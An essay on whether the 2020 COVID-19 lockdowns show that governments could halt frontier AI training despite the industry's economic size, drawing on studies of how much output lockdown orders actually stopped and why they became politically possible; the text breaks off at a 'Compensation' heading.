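# COVID-19 lockdowns as evidence on whether an industry can grow too large to halt

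## What is the argument, and what claim does it answer?

In the spring of 2020, most of the world's governments issued lockdowns, legal orders that closed workplaces or told people to stay at home, to slow the spread of COVID-19. A large part of economic activity stopped within weeks. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) now cite the lockdowns to answer the claim that AI is, or will soon be, too big a part of the economy for a government to stop. They argue that governments closed sectors much larger than AI in 2020, at very short notice, because they believed they faced an emergency.

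The dispute is about political feasibility, meaning whether a government could adopt a measure and keep it in force, given the support and opposition it would meet. Even someone who thinks the lockdowns were a mistake can learn from them what governments are able to do.

Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training is the long and costly computation that produces a new model, and a halt is a government-enforced stop to training more capable frontier models. People and firms can still use the models they already have. Some writers use the word more broadly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that wants frontier development stopped, uses "Halt" to mean stopping both the development and deployment of frontier systems, which would cost more.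 An industry's GDP share is its value added (what it produces minus what it buys from other industries) as a fraction of national output.

This became a practical question in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI firms to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026). President Trump refused. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes the refusal to rivalry with China and thinks major safety legislation is unlikely before major incidents.

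Amodei's slowdown falls well short of a halt. In late November he wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quotes this line and disagrees with it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Amodei's reasons in that passage are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He does not mention the industry's size there. So people can doubt that a halt is feasible without believing that the AI industry has grown too large to halt. Evidence from the lockdowns bears mainly on the belief about size.

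### The claim that AI is too large to halt

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's chief adviser on AI until March 2026, has stated that belief most bluntly. In late 2025 he wrote on the social network X that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth, and added: "A reversal would risk recession. We can't afford to go backwards." Matthew Scherer quoted the remark in the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* and took it as a hint that the industry would one day ask for public money. Sacks denied this the next day and repeated that he opposed bailouts, according to Asianet Newsable's *David Sacks clarifies he remains opposed to AI bailouts*.

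The arguments against letting a firm fail and against stopping an industry sound alike, but they rest on different claims. A firm is "too big to fail" if the government feels obliged to rescue it. The claim at issue here is that a government could not bring itself to stop the industry even if it wanted to. Sacks came much closer to this claim in May 2026, when he wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026) reports the remark along with his figure that AI made up 75% of GDP growth in the first quarter.

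That figure is a share of GDP growth, which is easy to confuse with a share of GDP. According to Bove, the US economy grew 2% in the quarter, and business spending on information-processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points of that, or 76%. The 1.52 points overstate AI's contribution because they include software and research of every kind. If the economy had grown 4%, the same spending would have made up 38% of growth, though the industry would have been the same size. Consumer spending made up 68.1% of GDP but contributed only 1.08 points of growth. Asianet Newsable confused the two measures when it reported Sacks's earlier post, changing half of GDP growth to nearly half of GDP.

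An industry's share of growth can still matter politically, because voters notice recessions. A reader asked the columnist Matthew Yglesias whether a slowdown would burst the AI bubble, sink the economy and leave politicians no choice but to keep racing, even if the administration came to accept that AI was dangerous. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) objected that people who subtract data-center construction from growth assume the rest of the economy would stay the same, when the workers, money and materials would be used elsewhere. This is surely right over several years. It is less comforting over the few months that can decide an election, because builders and lenders need time to find other work for their people and capital.

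Others make the claim without figures. Under *On the political feasibility of stopping AI*, a post on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI risk, a commenter wrote that removing "the only healthy/growing segment of the economy" would be "beyond the pale" for a public that already distrusts its government. Official attitudes also support the claim. The AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail* describes a US position that treats AI as an exceptional sector, central to the country's economy and security. Scherer argues that the industry is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy, but political feasibility may depend more on how important officials believe an industry is than on how important it actually is.

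The milder version has better arguments behind it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments that came to see frontier AI as unacceptably dangerous could restrain it now, with preparation, but may lose that ability. He describes fifteen ways they might lose it, through untracked chips, cheaper training methods, the creation of models too dangerous to contain, and politics, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He rates five as "almost impossible", all of them technical. One is the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, since nobody can prove that every copy of a file is gone.

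Barnett's list covers economic weight under "societal dependence and public support", which he rates "difficult". As AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the most visible drawbacks of restraint grow. Investors stake large sums on further progress, and voters may come to like the products. But Barnett also thinks that job losses or misuse could turn the public against the industry, and that a regime that left existing models running would be much easier to bear. Such a regime is technically possible because training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, while running it takes only a few.

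Barnett does not name a GDP share beyond which restraint becomes impossible. He writes that there are no clear "points of no return" for any of his fifteen pathways, and sees this as a reason to act early, because governments may discover a threshold only after crossing it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The idea that technologies become harder to control as they age is much older than the present debate. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave it its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can change or stop it cheaply, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, firms have invested, workers have trained, and other technologies have come to depend on it, so change is slow and expensive. Scholars call this Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions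 that later governments can correct, and Barnett's recommendations (keep track of AI chips, keep their production in few places) have a similar aim.

Collingridge described how a technology becomes more expensive to control as other activities come to depend on it. He did not describe a point at which control becomes impossible. How much other activities depend on a technology is only loosely connected with its share of GDP. Electricity supply is a small part of most economies, yet hardly any government would switch it off for a month. Restaurants and hotels employ many people, but most countries can do without them for a while. Someone who infers from AI's GDP share that no government could halt it is therefore going well beyond Collingridge's argument.

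### Three versions of the claim

"Too large to halt" can mean at least three things, and the lockdowns provide different evidence about each. Below, s stands for an industry's share of GDP.

In the strict version, there is a threshold value of economic size, s, above which no government would halt an industry for any reason, including a grave emergency. Sacks's remarks suggest this when people quote them alone, though the harm he literally asserts is a recession, which governments do sometimes accept.

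The graded version has no such threshold. The larger the industry, the more serious an emergency must be before a government will act. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about AI and economic growth, comes close to this position. It argues that AI that can widely replace human labor could be worth orders of magnitude more than any other recent innovation, which gives governments a strong incentive to allow it. But it does not rule out that regulation will hold AI back, especially if large and visible failures "scare people into action". Barnett's account of dependence is also graded.

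The weakest version is the probabilistic one, that a halt becomes less likely as s rises. It follows from the graded version if graver emergencies are rarer. Suppose an emergency grave enough to stop a small industry strikes at random about once every ten years, and one grave enough to stop a large industry about once every hundred. The chance of at least one in the next decade is then about 63% for the small industry and about 10% for the large one. With odds like these, which are invented for illustration, someone could think a halt of AI quite possible in principle and still bet against it.

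### The reply from 2020

People mostly make the comparison with the lockdowns in short forum comments, and they seldom spell out the steps. One commenter, who proposed an "AI lockdown", argued that early in the pandemic the safest course was to avoid contact with everyone because nobody could tell who was infected, and that testing and contact tracing later allowed a cheaper and more precise response. The commenter thought the world was still at the early stage with AI and should stop until researchers understood the risks better. The commenter answered the objection that this would cost too much by saying that society had accepted large economic losses to prevent COVID deaths.

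Most of that is an argument about what it would be rational to do. Only the last point concerns feasibility, and the commenter was pessimistic about the politics because most people had not begun to think of highly capable AI as a real prospect. A respondent in the same discussion was more hopeful, arguing that opinion could change very quickly, as it had with the lockdowns, when people went from "doubt" to "doing" once the evidence was overwhelming. The respondent concluded that somebody should have a detailed plan ready for that moment.

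Participants in another forum debate made similar remarks in mid-2026, with a recent example to draw on. That June, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *'All Together Now' in AI*. Although the order restricted only sales and not training, one participant cited it to argue that a frightened government could stop development at the big American companies almost at once and settle the details afterwards. One objection to the lockdown comparison was that lockdowns had become widely unpopular after the first round. The reply was that a pause in AI research would barely disturb most people's lives.

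Opponents of restraining AI also cite the pandemic. The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026), a column in a conservative American outlet, calls for pausing the panic instead of AI. The Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* treats the pandemic as a reason to doubt that the institutions expected to restrain AI are fit to do so. Neither argues that governments lack the power to close things. If anything, critics of the lockdowns fear that governments find it too easy.

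Written out in full, the lockdown argument runs like this:

1. In 2020 governments closed, by order, activities with a combined GDP share of x.
2. They did so within weeks, because they perceived an emergency, meaning a widely shared belief that severe harm was close and that ordinary trade-offs no longer applied.
3. AI's GDP share is smaller than x.
4. So if an economic-size threshold exists, it lies above x, and AI has not reached it.
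5. A government could come to perceive AI as an emergency of similar gravity.
6. No other difference between AI and the sectors closed in 2020, such as competition with rival states, would keep the government from acting.
7. So a halt of AI is politically feasible, given such an emergency.

The first four steps are a refutation, and they can succeed even if the fifth and sixth are false. A strict threshold is a claim about every government and every emergency, so a single counterexample refutes it. But the counterexample rules out only thresholds below x. A defender could move the threshold higher, or object that x adds together thousands of restaurants, shops and theaters that never acted as one industry with one lobby. The second reply has some force, but it implies that political organization protects an industry, rather than size.

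The lockdowns are consistent with the graded version, since it requires a grave emergency and there was one in 2020. But the graded version also implies that a less grave emergency is enough to halt a smaller industry. If COVID-19, as governments perceived it, was grave enough to close activities with a share of x, then an equally grave emergency would be enough to halt AI as long as AI's share stays below x. Anyone who accepts the graded version and still thinks such an emergency would not be enough must identify an obstacle other than size.

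The lockdowns are weak evidence against the probabilistic version of the claim, that size makes a halt less likely. Many governments acted, but they did so in the same months, against the same virus and while watching one another, so their decisions are closer to one observation than to a hundred. Testing the claim would require comparing large and small industries that faced similar alarms and counting how many of each governments left open.

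## How much of the economy stopped in 2020, and how much of it by order?

The lockdown argument starts from x, the combined GDP share of the activities that governments closed by order in 2020. People who make the argument rarely give a figure for x. Possible values range from more than 80% to a few percent, depending on whether one counts the people who lived under closure orders, the industries the orders covered, all the output lost, or only the output lost because of the orders.

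The highest figure comes from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor. The second edition of its *COVID-19 and the world of work*, dated April 7, 2020, put 81% of the world's 3.3 billion workers in countries with required or recommended workplace closures. That share includes nurses, farmers and people who kept working from home, as well as everyone in countries where closing was only recommended, so governments had sent home fewer than four in five workers. The third edition, three weeks later, lowered the share to 68%, mainly because China had reopened its workplaces.

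According to the ILO, 20% of the world's workers lived in countries that had closed all but essential workplaces on May 17. Another 69% lived where the government required some sectors or groups of workers to stop, and 5% where it only recommended closing. In May the ILO also estimated that working hours in the second quarter would be about 10.7% below their level at the end of 2019, the equivalent of 305 million full-time jobs. By that estimate, roughly nine-tenths of the world's work continued, even though nearly every worker lived under some kind of closure, required or recommended.

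### The fall in output

US GDP fell by about 9% in the second quarter of 2020. That is an annual rate of 31.4%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product by Industry, 2nd Quarter 2020 and Annual Update*. The annual rate is how much the economy would have shrunk if it had kept falling at the same pace for a year. Private producers of goods and private producers of services each lost about a tenth of their output, and 20 of 22 industry groups contributed to the decline. No American government had closed that many industry groups, so much of the loss must have had causes other than direct orders to close.

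UK GDP fell by 19.8% in the second quarter of 2020, after a fall of 2.5% in the first, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Services fell by 19.2%, production by 16.3% and construction by 35.7%, according to Retail Economics' *GDP Q2 2020 Quarterly National Accounts*. The worst quarterly fall in GDP in the 2008 recession was 2.1%. British statisticians do not annualize quarterly changes as American ones do, so the British figures look smaller by comparison. Annualized, the 19.8% fall would be about 59%.

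Statisticians in both countries have since revised these figures. The ONS first estimated a fall of 20.4%, then revised it to 19.8% that autumn. The ONS (2025) found that its growth figures for the quarters of 2020 to 2022 moved by an average of 0.7 percentage points in the three years after it first published them. Figures for quarters as extreme as this one may have moved by more, but a revision of one or two percentage points would not change the lockdown argument.

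On March 26, at the height of a strict lockdown, France's statistical office estimated that the economy was running at about 65% of its normal level. *Supply and demand shocks in the COVID-19 pandemic* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2020) cites this early figure alongside its own estimates for the United States. The French figure describes a moment rather than a quarter, so it isn't directly comparable with the British 19.8%.

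### The share closed and the output lost

National totals do not show which industries stopped, or why. In mid-April 2020, before official figures for the spring existed, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tried to work this out for each US industry.

They began with the supply side, meaning the work that closures would prevent. The federal government had not published a definitive list of essential industries, those allowed to keep working during a lockdown, so the researchers used Italy's. By that list, 36% of American workers had non-essential jobs. To estimate how many of them could work from home, four of the researchers judged which of 332 work activities a person could do there, then calculated the share of such activities in each of 740 occupations. The share was 100% for credit analysts and zero for tire builders. They estimated that about a fifth of all workers had non-essential jobs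 that could not be done remotely, and that closing those jobs would remove 18% of the value added in the economy.

To estimate the demand side, meaning how much spending frightened customers would withhold, the researchers used a projection that the Congressional Budget Office had made in 2006 for a severe influenza pandemic. It assumed that demand would fall by 80% for restaurants, hotels and entertainment, by 67% for transport and by 10% for most goods, while demand for healthcare would rise by 15%. These changes alone would remove 8% of value added. The supply and demand losses overlap, because a restaurant that may not open and has no customers loses its revenue only once. The researchers therefore counted only the larger loss for each industry, which gave a total of 22%. They note that the OECD had reached about 25% by a similar method.

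The loss varied greatly by industry. It reached 80% in hotels and restaurants, and was zero in legal services, power generation and scientific research.

These are predictions for a moment of full closure. The 9% fall in American GDP is less than half as large, partly because it is an average over three months in which some states reopened, and partly because the comparison quarter already included the first weeks of the shutdown. Italy's list may also have been a poor guide to American practice. Still, 18% is a reasonable estimate of how much of the American economy an Italian-style lockdown would have stopped by order. The affected industries made up more than 18% of GDP, but some of their staff kept working from home.

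None of these percentages is the amount of GDP lost over the year, and people easily confuse the two. If an industry has a GDP share s, its output falls by a proportion c, and the fall lasts for a fraction t of a year, then

loss as a share of the year's output = s × c × t.

If a sector that makes up 10% of GDP loses 60% of its output for three months, the loss is 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.015, or 1.5% of a year's output. Politicians could truthfully describe this as the government closing a tenth of the economy or as a closure that cost 1.5% of GDP. By the same arithmetic, the 22% shock would cost 5.5% of a year's output if it lasted three months.

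The formula leaves out damage to suppliers and customers elsewhere. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite a model that follows losses along supply chains, in which six weeks of social distancing lower annual GDP by 5.6%. Applying their own 22% to six weeks of the year gives only about 2.5%. The two models start from different inputs, but the gap suggests that this damage can be large.

Whether AI is larger than what governments closed in 2020 depends on how AI's share of GDP compares with s, the share that governments closed. The product s × c × t, which gives the GDP lost over the whole year, is for comparing costs. Comparing AI's share with that loss makes the lockdowns look like a smaller precedent than they were.

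### How much the orders added

Voluntary distancing is a harder problem for the first premise, because it reduced activity through people's fear of infection rather than through government orders. If most customers would have stayed away anyway, governments closed businesses that had already lost most of their trade.

Deaths rose, frightened people stayed home, and officials issued orders, all within a couple of weeks, so a simple before-and-after comparison attributes the whole drop in activity to the orders. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) show in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* how large this error can be. They used location data from about 45 million American phones to count customer visits to 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries between March and mid-May 2020. When they compared visits only by whether a shelter-in-place order was in force, the orders seemed to cut visits by half.

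They then compared businesses within the same commuting zone, an area in which people live, work and shop, where one side of a state or county line was under an order and the other was not. In the Quad Cities area, for example, Moline and Rock Island, in Illinois, were under a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, next door in Iowa, never were. People on both sides read about the same outbreak and had similar reasons to be afraid, and visits collapsed on both sides. Overall, visits fell by 60 percentage points, and the orders explained about 7 of those points.

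Several checks support this. Goolsbee and Syverson got nearly the same result whether one of the places they compared never had an order or only imposed one later. When states lifted their orders, visits rose by only about 5%. Customers did not travel farther to shop once an order came into force, so they were not simply crossing the border to avoid it. They also seem to have stayed away out of fear, since the busiest fifth of businesses in each industry lost over 70% of their traffic, while the quietest fifth lost about 45%.

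The phone data record visits, not spending, so a family that shopped half as often but bought twice as much each time would appear as a loss. The sample covers shops, restaurants, gyms and similar businesses, but not factories.

A comparison of Denmark and Sweden gives much the same result. Sheridan, Andersen and colleagues (2020), in *Social distancing laws cause only small losses of economic activity*, studied customers of a large Scandinavian bank. The virus had hit both countries about equally hard, but only Denmark imposed significant restrictions. Spending dropped by about 25% in Sweden and by 4 percentage points more in Denmark (95% confidence interval 3 to 5). If Danish spending would have fallen as much as Swedish spending without the restrictions, the restrictions accounted for roughly a seventh of the Danish fall.

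That 4-point difference is the net of two opposite effects. The Danish restrictions reduced spending among the young, especially in restaurants and bars, according to the University of Copenhagen's *In Scandinavia, corona restrictions only led to minor drop in consumer spending*. They probably also slowed the virus, so older Danes had less reason to isolate themselves than older Swedes did and cut their spending less. The national average therefore understates how much business Copenhagen's bars lost to the restrictions.

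East Asia offers further evidence that economies can slump without mandatory lockdowns. *Japan's voluntary lockdown* examines why people there changed their behavior even though the government's measures had no legal force. Goolsbee and Syverson cite work on South Korea, where employment fell sharply in the regions with the worst outbreaks although the country did not impose large lockdowns.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gave orders a larger role. In a chapter of its October 2020 *World Economic Outlook*, Caselli, Grigoli and colleagues (2020) used Google's records of how many people visited shops, workplaces and other locations in 128 countries. They separately estimated how mobility responded to tighter rules at a given stage of the epidemic and to rising case numbers under given rules. A full lockdown, with every measure that governments used, cut mobility by about 25% within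 a week. Each doubling of daily cases cut it by about 2%, so ten doublings, from 1 case a day to about 1,000, would reduce it by nearly a fifth.

The IMF's "The Great Lockdown: Dissecting the Economic Effects" concluded that orders and voluntary distancing played a "near comparable role" over the first three months of each country's epidemic. Voluntary distancing played a larger role in rich countries than in poor ones, where few people have savings to live on or a job they can do from home.

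To separate the effect of orders from that of fear, the chapter also looks at 15 Group of Twenty countries that locked down nationally because of severe local outbreaks. Mobility fell strongly even in regions with few cases, where people had less reason to be afraid. This is the chapter's best evidence that orders reduced mobility considerably, independent of fear.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an order. Goolsbee and Syverson's 7 points are the effect of stay-at-home orders, which governments usually issued last, after restricting travel, closing schools, banning events and shutting some workplaces. Caselli and colleagues point out that a measure introduced late will look weak, because earlier ones have already reduced people's movement. Their own estimate of 25% covers all the measures together.

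Comparing neighbors can also mislead. People in Iowa can see an order in Illinois as a sign that officials are worried. If they stay home as a result, a comparison across the border treats their decision as voluntary, though the order caused it. The border studies therefore probably understate the effect of orders. The IMF acknowledges that its method is likely to err in the other direction. The method detects voluntary distancing only through people's reaction to local case numbers, so it misses those who stayed home because of a health official's speech or news of a celebrity's illness.

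The studies also cover different activities. Caselli and colleagues examined job advertisements from 22 countries and found that those in hospitality, food and personal care began to fall before stay-at-home orders, as customers stayed away, while those in manufacturing fell at about the time of the orders. A car factory does not need customers on site. Its sales may fall, but usually later, and it can keep producing until someone stops it. Neither the American phone data nor the Scandinavian bank data would show a halt in factory production, so both miss the part of the economy where orders probably mattered most.

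Other research has not settled the question. Goolsbee and Syverson cite a study that attributes 60% of the fall in US employment to state distancing policies, but they object that the study cannot rule out that employment began falling before the policies started. The ONS (2020) observed that Britain's record falls were especially common in the industries most exposed to government restrictions. Either the restrictions or people's own caution could explain this pattern, since governments restricted the crowded indoor places that people were already avoiding.

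Orders seem to have caused a minority of the fall for shops and restaurants in rich countries, perhaps as little as an eighth. They caused a much larger share for factories. Half is a sensible upper estimate for a rich economy as a whole, because the IMF found that orders and voluntary behaviour contributed about equally across all countries, and that voluntary behaviour contributed more in rich ones.

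### What remains of the first premise

In the earlier example, a sector that produces 10% of GDP lost 60% of its output for a quarter of a year, which reduced annual GDP by 1.5%. If orders caused only 7 of the 60 points, as in the American phone data, they reduced annual GDP by less than 0.2% (0.10 × 0.07 × 0.25). If they caused half the fall, they reduced it by 0.75%.

If the same range applies, very roughly, to whole economies, government orders alone caused between an eighth and a half of the fall in output in the second quarter. That is about 1% to 4.5% of the quarter's GDP in the United States and 2.5% to 10% in Britain. Both are much smaller than the 18% of American value added that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues expected closures to stop, or the ILO's 81%. An industry worth a few percent of GDP is much smaller than that 18%, but not clearly smaller than the share of American output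 lost to government orders alone.

Governments did forbid activities worth roughly a fifth of GDP, so the first premise is true as people usually state it. But it is weaker than it sounds, because the orders overrode a smaller economic interest than the headline fall in GDP suggests. A restaurant owner whose tables are mostly empty has less to lose from a closing order than one with a full dining room, and less reason to fight it.

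The lowest figures may understate the precedent, because orders aimed at particular businesses did a lot of damage to those businesses even where the total effect was small. Goolsbee and Syverson estimate that restrictions on restaurants and bars reduced visits to them by almost 30% and raised visits to grocers and other food stores by 27%. Orders against non-essential businesses cut their traffic by about a third. Much of the trade moved to competitors that were allowed to stay open, so the orders had little effect on the national total, but the owners who had to close still lost business. A halt of frontier AI would also be aimed at a particular industry, so the effect on restaurants is a better guide than the 7-point average to the interests such an order would override.

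Officials also did not know in March 2020 that fear would cause most of the slump. The studies came later, when many people took it for granted that the orders had caused it. Early in the pandemic *The Wall Street Journal*, in a passage quoted on Political Wire, described governments as trying to "put swaths of national economies in an induced coma", which it said they had never attempted. A leader who expects to be blamed for a collapse of 10% or 20% and signs the order anyway has shown a willingness to stop that much of the economy, even if later studies find that the order itself stopped less.

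A government that wanted to halt AI could not count on fear to reduce activity before it issued an order. People avoided restaurants in 2020 because they could catch the virus there. The dangers that lead some people to want a halt to AI are no greater for its users than for other people, so even a user who believes in them has little private reason to stop. Users are not abandoning AI out of fear, and the companies that train new models have strong commercial reasons to continue. A halt to training would let people keep using existing models, but nearly all of the reduction in training would have to come from the order itself, while the industry still had its customers and revenue.

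## Why did lockdowns become politically possible within weeks?

Before 2020, few pandemic planners expected governments to confine whole populations, and many advised against much milder measures. *Disease Mitigation Measures in the Control of Pandemic Influenza* (Inglesby, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the options for a severe influenza pandemic, considering whether each would slow the disease, whether officials could carry it out, and whether it was politically viable. D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign that eradicated smallpox, co-wrote the paper. It recommended that large-scale quarantine, the confinement of whole groups of possibly infected people, such as the residents of a city, be "eliminated from serious consideration".

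Inglesby and colleagues drew part of their evidence from Toronto. During the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a respiratory disease caused by a related coronavirus, health officials there asked about 30,000 people to stay home, although there were fewer than 500 cases. Officials had to persuade each family, explain the rules and arrange food deliveries. Inglesby and colleagues doubted that a large country could do this for months. They also opposed closing restaurants, theaters and malls for the eight weeks a local epidemic might last, and thought many hourly workers could not afford to stay home. But they conceded that there was too little experience to predict how a modern population would respond to long closures.

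The World Health Organization (WHO) was still cautious 13 years later. Its influenza guidance, *Non-pharmaceutical public health measures* (2019), did not recommend home quarantine even for people who had been near a confirmed case. WHO saw "no obvious rationale" for it and expected considerable difficulty in carrying it out. The guidance did allow workplace closures as a last step in an extraordinarily severe pandemic, and limits on travel within a country early in one, so critics of lockdowns go too far when they sometimes cite it as ruling lockdowns out. American planners were more open to quarantine. CDC's *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (2017) included voluntary home quarantine for people who lived with a patient.

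Still, nobody in these documents proposed ordering a whole healthy population to stay home. Heather Hallett, the judge who chairs Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, found that none of the United Kingdom's four governments had planned for a mandatory lockdown. She called this failure "remarkable" in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*.

In *People don't agree with lockdown and try to undermine the scientists* (Whipple, 2020), a December interview in *The Times*, Neil Ferguson recalled that people's sense of what was possible changed dramatically between January and March. Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, had advised the British government. When China locked down Wuhan in January, he and his colleagues assumed that a European democracy could never do the same. After Italy did, he said, "we realised we could."

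That is one man's memory, nine months later, but other evidence supports it. John Edmunds sat with Ferguson on SAGE, the committee of scientists that advised British ministers. *Decision making in a crisis* (Nickson, Thomas and Mullens-Burgess 2020), a study for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, quotes him as saying that SAGE's members had not modeled a lockdown until mid-March because "it didn't seem to be on the agenda", and that Italy's lockdown opened the "policy space". The study also cites someone inside the government who described a "cognitive barrier" that officials had to get past.

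Expert opinion on what a democracy could do therefore reversed in about two months, because it had rested largely on a lack of precedents and a single precedent was enough to overturn it. Any claim that a halt of AI is infeasible because no government has tried one has the same weakness, though claims about a particular obstacle, such as Barnett's point that nobody can recall every copy of a released model, do not. Experts can also be too hopeful. The BBC reported that Patrick Vallance, the British government's chief scientific adviser, later said scientists had been "wrong" to think they could use milder restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave of infections.

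### Forecasts of deaths

The best-known forecast was Report 9, which Ferguson's team at Imperial College published on March 16. The report compared mitigation, which slows an epidemic, with suppression, which cuts contact between people so far that the epidemic shrinks. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if no one took any action. Anyone could check the rough size of the British figure. If 80% of 66 million people catch a virus that kills 0.9% of those it infects, about 475,000 die.

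The comparison between the two strategies mattered more to ministers, because Britain was already attempting mitigation. According to Nickson and colleagues, the new modeling implied that continuing mitigation could lead to more than 200,000 excess deaths and demand for hospital beds at least eight times the supply, even with emergency capacity. Stricter measures might keep deaths to between 20,000 and 50,000.

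New Statesman (2020) credits the response to Report 9 with hastening Britain into lockdown. The dates suggest that the report influenced the decision but was not its only cause. SAGE discussed the results on March 12, four days before publication. Prime Minister Boris Johnson agreed in principle to a lockdown on March 14 but did not announce one until March 23. Italy had locked down nationally on March 9, so its government cannot have been reacting to the report.

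Frightening forecasts were not new either. Hallett found that all four governments already knew of a reasonable worst-case scenario in which the virus infected up to 80% of the population and killed a very large number of people. They did so little about it that she called February "a lost month". Officials had long used worst cases for planning, and apparently did not treat this one as a prediction.

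### Hospitals in Lombardy

In early March, hospitals in Lombardy, a rich region of northern Italy, ran short of intensive care beds, and doctors described having to choose whom to treat. Nickson and colleagues write that by then the British government was making its major decisions to avoid a repeat of the scenes in Italian hospitals. One of their interviewees recalled that the outbreak in Italy had made people in government realize the crisis would not stay in China.

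Italy also gave ministers a measurable limit. They could compare the expected number of patients with the number of intensive care beds and estimate when the beds would run out. On March 23, SAGE's modelers warned that London was "very likely" to run out by the end of the month, and Johnson announced the lockdown that evening. Nickson and colleagues doubt that a vaguer aim, such as minimizing deaths, would have forced a decision unless ministers had been willing to name a number of deaths they would not accept.

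Until then, worries about the economy and civil liberties had held ministers back. Graham Medley, another member of SAGE, called the timing of the lockdown "entirely political". Economic cost therefore delayed the decision by days or weeks but did not prevent it. The delay may have made the eventual closure larger. Hallett concluded that if the governments had introduced the milder restrictions of March 16 earlier, the lockdown might have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary. In her view, they "had no choice" by late March, but only because of their own earlier failures.

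A shortage of hospital beds is an unusually clear warning. It is much less certain that AI could cause similar alarm before it did great harm.

### Imitation between governments

Almost 80% of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted the same four restrictions within two weeks in March 2020. The countries differed widely in their hospitals, the age of their populations and how far the virus had spread. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) examines why they still acted at nearly the same time.

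A study of 36 countries recorded when each adopted measures such as closing schools and workplaces, banning public events and restricting movement. It then estimated what made a government that had not yet adopted a measure more likely to do so on a given day. Each additional country in the same region that had adopted the measure raised the daily rate of adoption by about 32% (95% confidence interval 13% to 54%), so three additional countries made the rate about 2.3 times as high. The number of deaths in a government's own country predicted its timing poorly.

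Domestic deaths could matter little in a government's decision to lock down. New Zealand imposed one of the world's strictest lockdowns on March 25, when it had about 200 known cases and no deaths.

Sebhatu and colleagues found that stronger democracies were slower to act, though the difference was barely statistically significant. These democracies also responded more strongly to what their neighbors did. The researchers suggest that when nobody knows whether a policy works, leaders risk less criticism by acting along with others than by looking slow. If so, each country that locks down lowers the political risk for others of doing the same and raises the risk of holding out.

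It is hard to tell whether governments copied each other or reacted to the same alarming events. The study counts days from each country's first case, so anything that alarmed all of Europe in the same week could look like copying. When the researchers allowed for a change on March 11, the day WHO declared a pandemic, their main results held. Adoption by nearby countries also had a stronger effect than adoption across the OECD as a whole, as one would expect if governments were watching their neighbors. But some of what the study measures as imitation may have been sensible learning from a neighbor's lockdown, since a virus that is filling hospitals across the border will probably arrive soon.

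### Public support and legal powers

Lockdowns were popular in the spring, when politicians imposed them. Just after Johnson's announcement, YouGov found that 93% of Britons backed the measures. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found in April that 66% of adults were more worried that states would lift restrictions too quickly than too slowly. Support declined later.

Ministers could not rely on public support in advance. On March 12, England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, warned that people might tire of restrictions that began too early. Four days later, SAGE agreed to base its advice on what hospitals needed rather than on the limited evidence about whether the public would comply. Fear probably explains much of the support that followed. Many people were already staying home, so an order required little more of them and gave them reason to expect that their neighbors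 would stay home too.

Some governments also had laws ready to use. The British government relied on existing public health legislation, and its regulations came into force three days after Johnson's speech. Hallett found that this allowed rapid action but weakened parliamentary scrutiny and left the public confused about the rules. New Zealand's cabinet used a civil defense act of 2002 and an epidemic act of 2006, according to *Government Authority and the Covid-19 Lockdown*. Elsewhere, legislators moved quickly, and Sebhatu and colleagues report that more than 100 countries had enacted emergency legislation by May 2020. Existing powers therefore saved time, but governments that lacked them could often obtain them within weeks.

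### The expectation that closures would be short

Some members of SAGE thought the public could bear a lockdown for no more than four or five weeks, while others prepared papers that assumed two to four months. On March 19, Johnson said Britain could "turn the tide" within 12 weeks. The White House called its first guidelines "15 Days to Slow the Spread".

The expected cost depended heavily on the expected length, since a five-week closure costs about a tenth as much as a year-long one. A leader who would have refused to close for a year could accept five weeks and decide later whether to extend the closure, when much of the cost was already in the past.

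In Report 9, the most famous forecast, Ferguson's team estimated that suppression would have to last until a vaccine arrived, because infections would otherwise rebound quickly, according to Imperial College London's *UK's Covid situation is 'bleak' as control measures may not work*. Britain's vaccination program began in December 2020. Ministers adopted the team's estimate of deaths much more readily than its estimate of how long suppression would have to last. They had reason to prefer a shorter estimate, since they had asked SAGE, in Ferguson's words, for measures that "would not have this country locked down for a year or more".

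### Compensation

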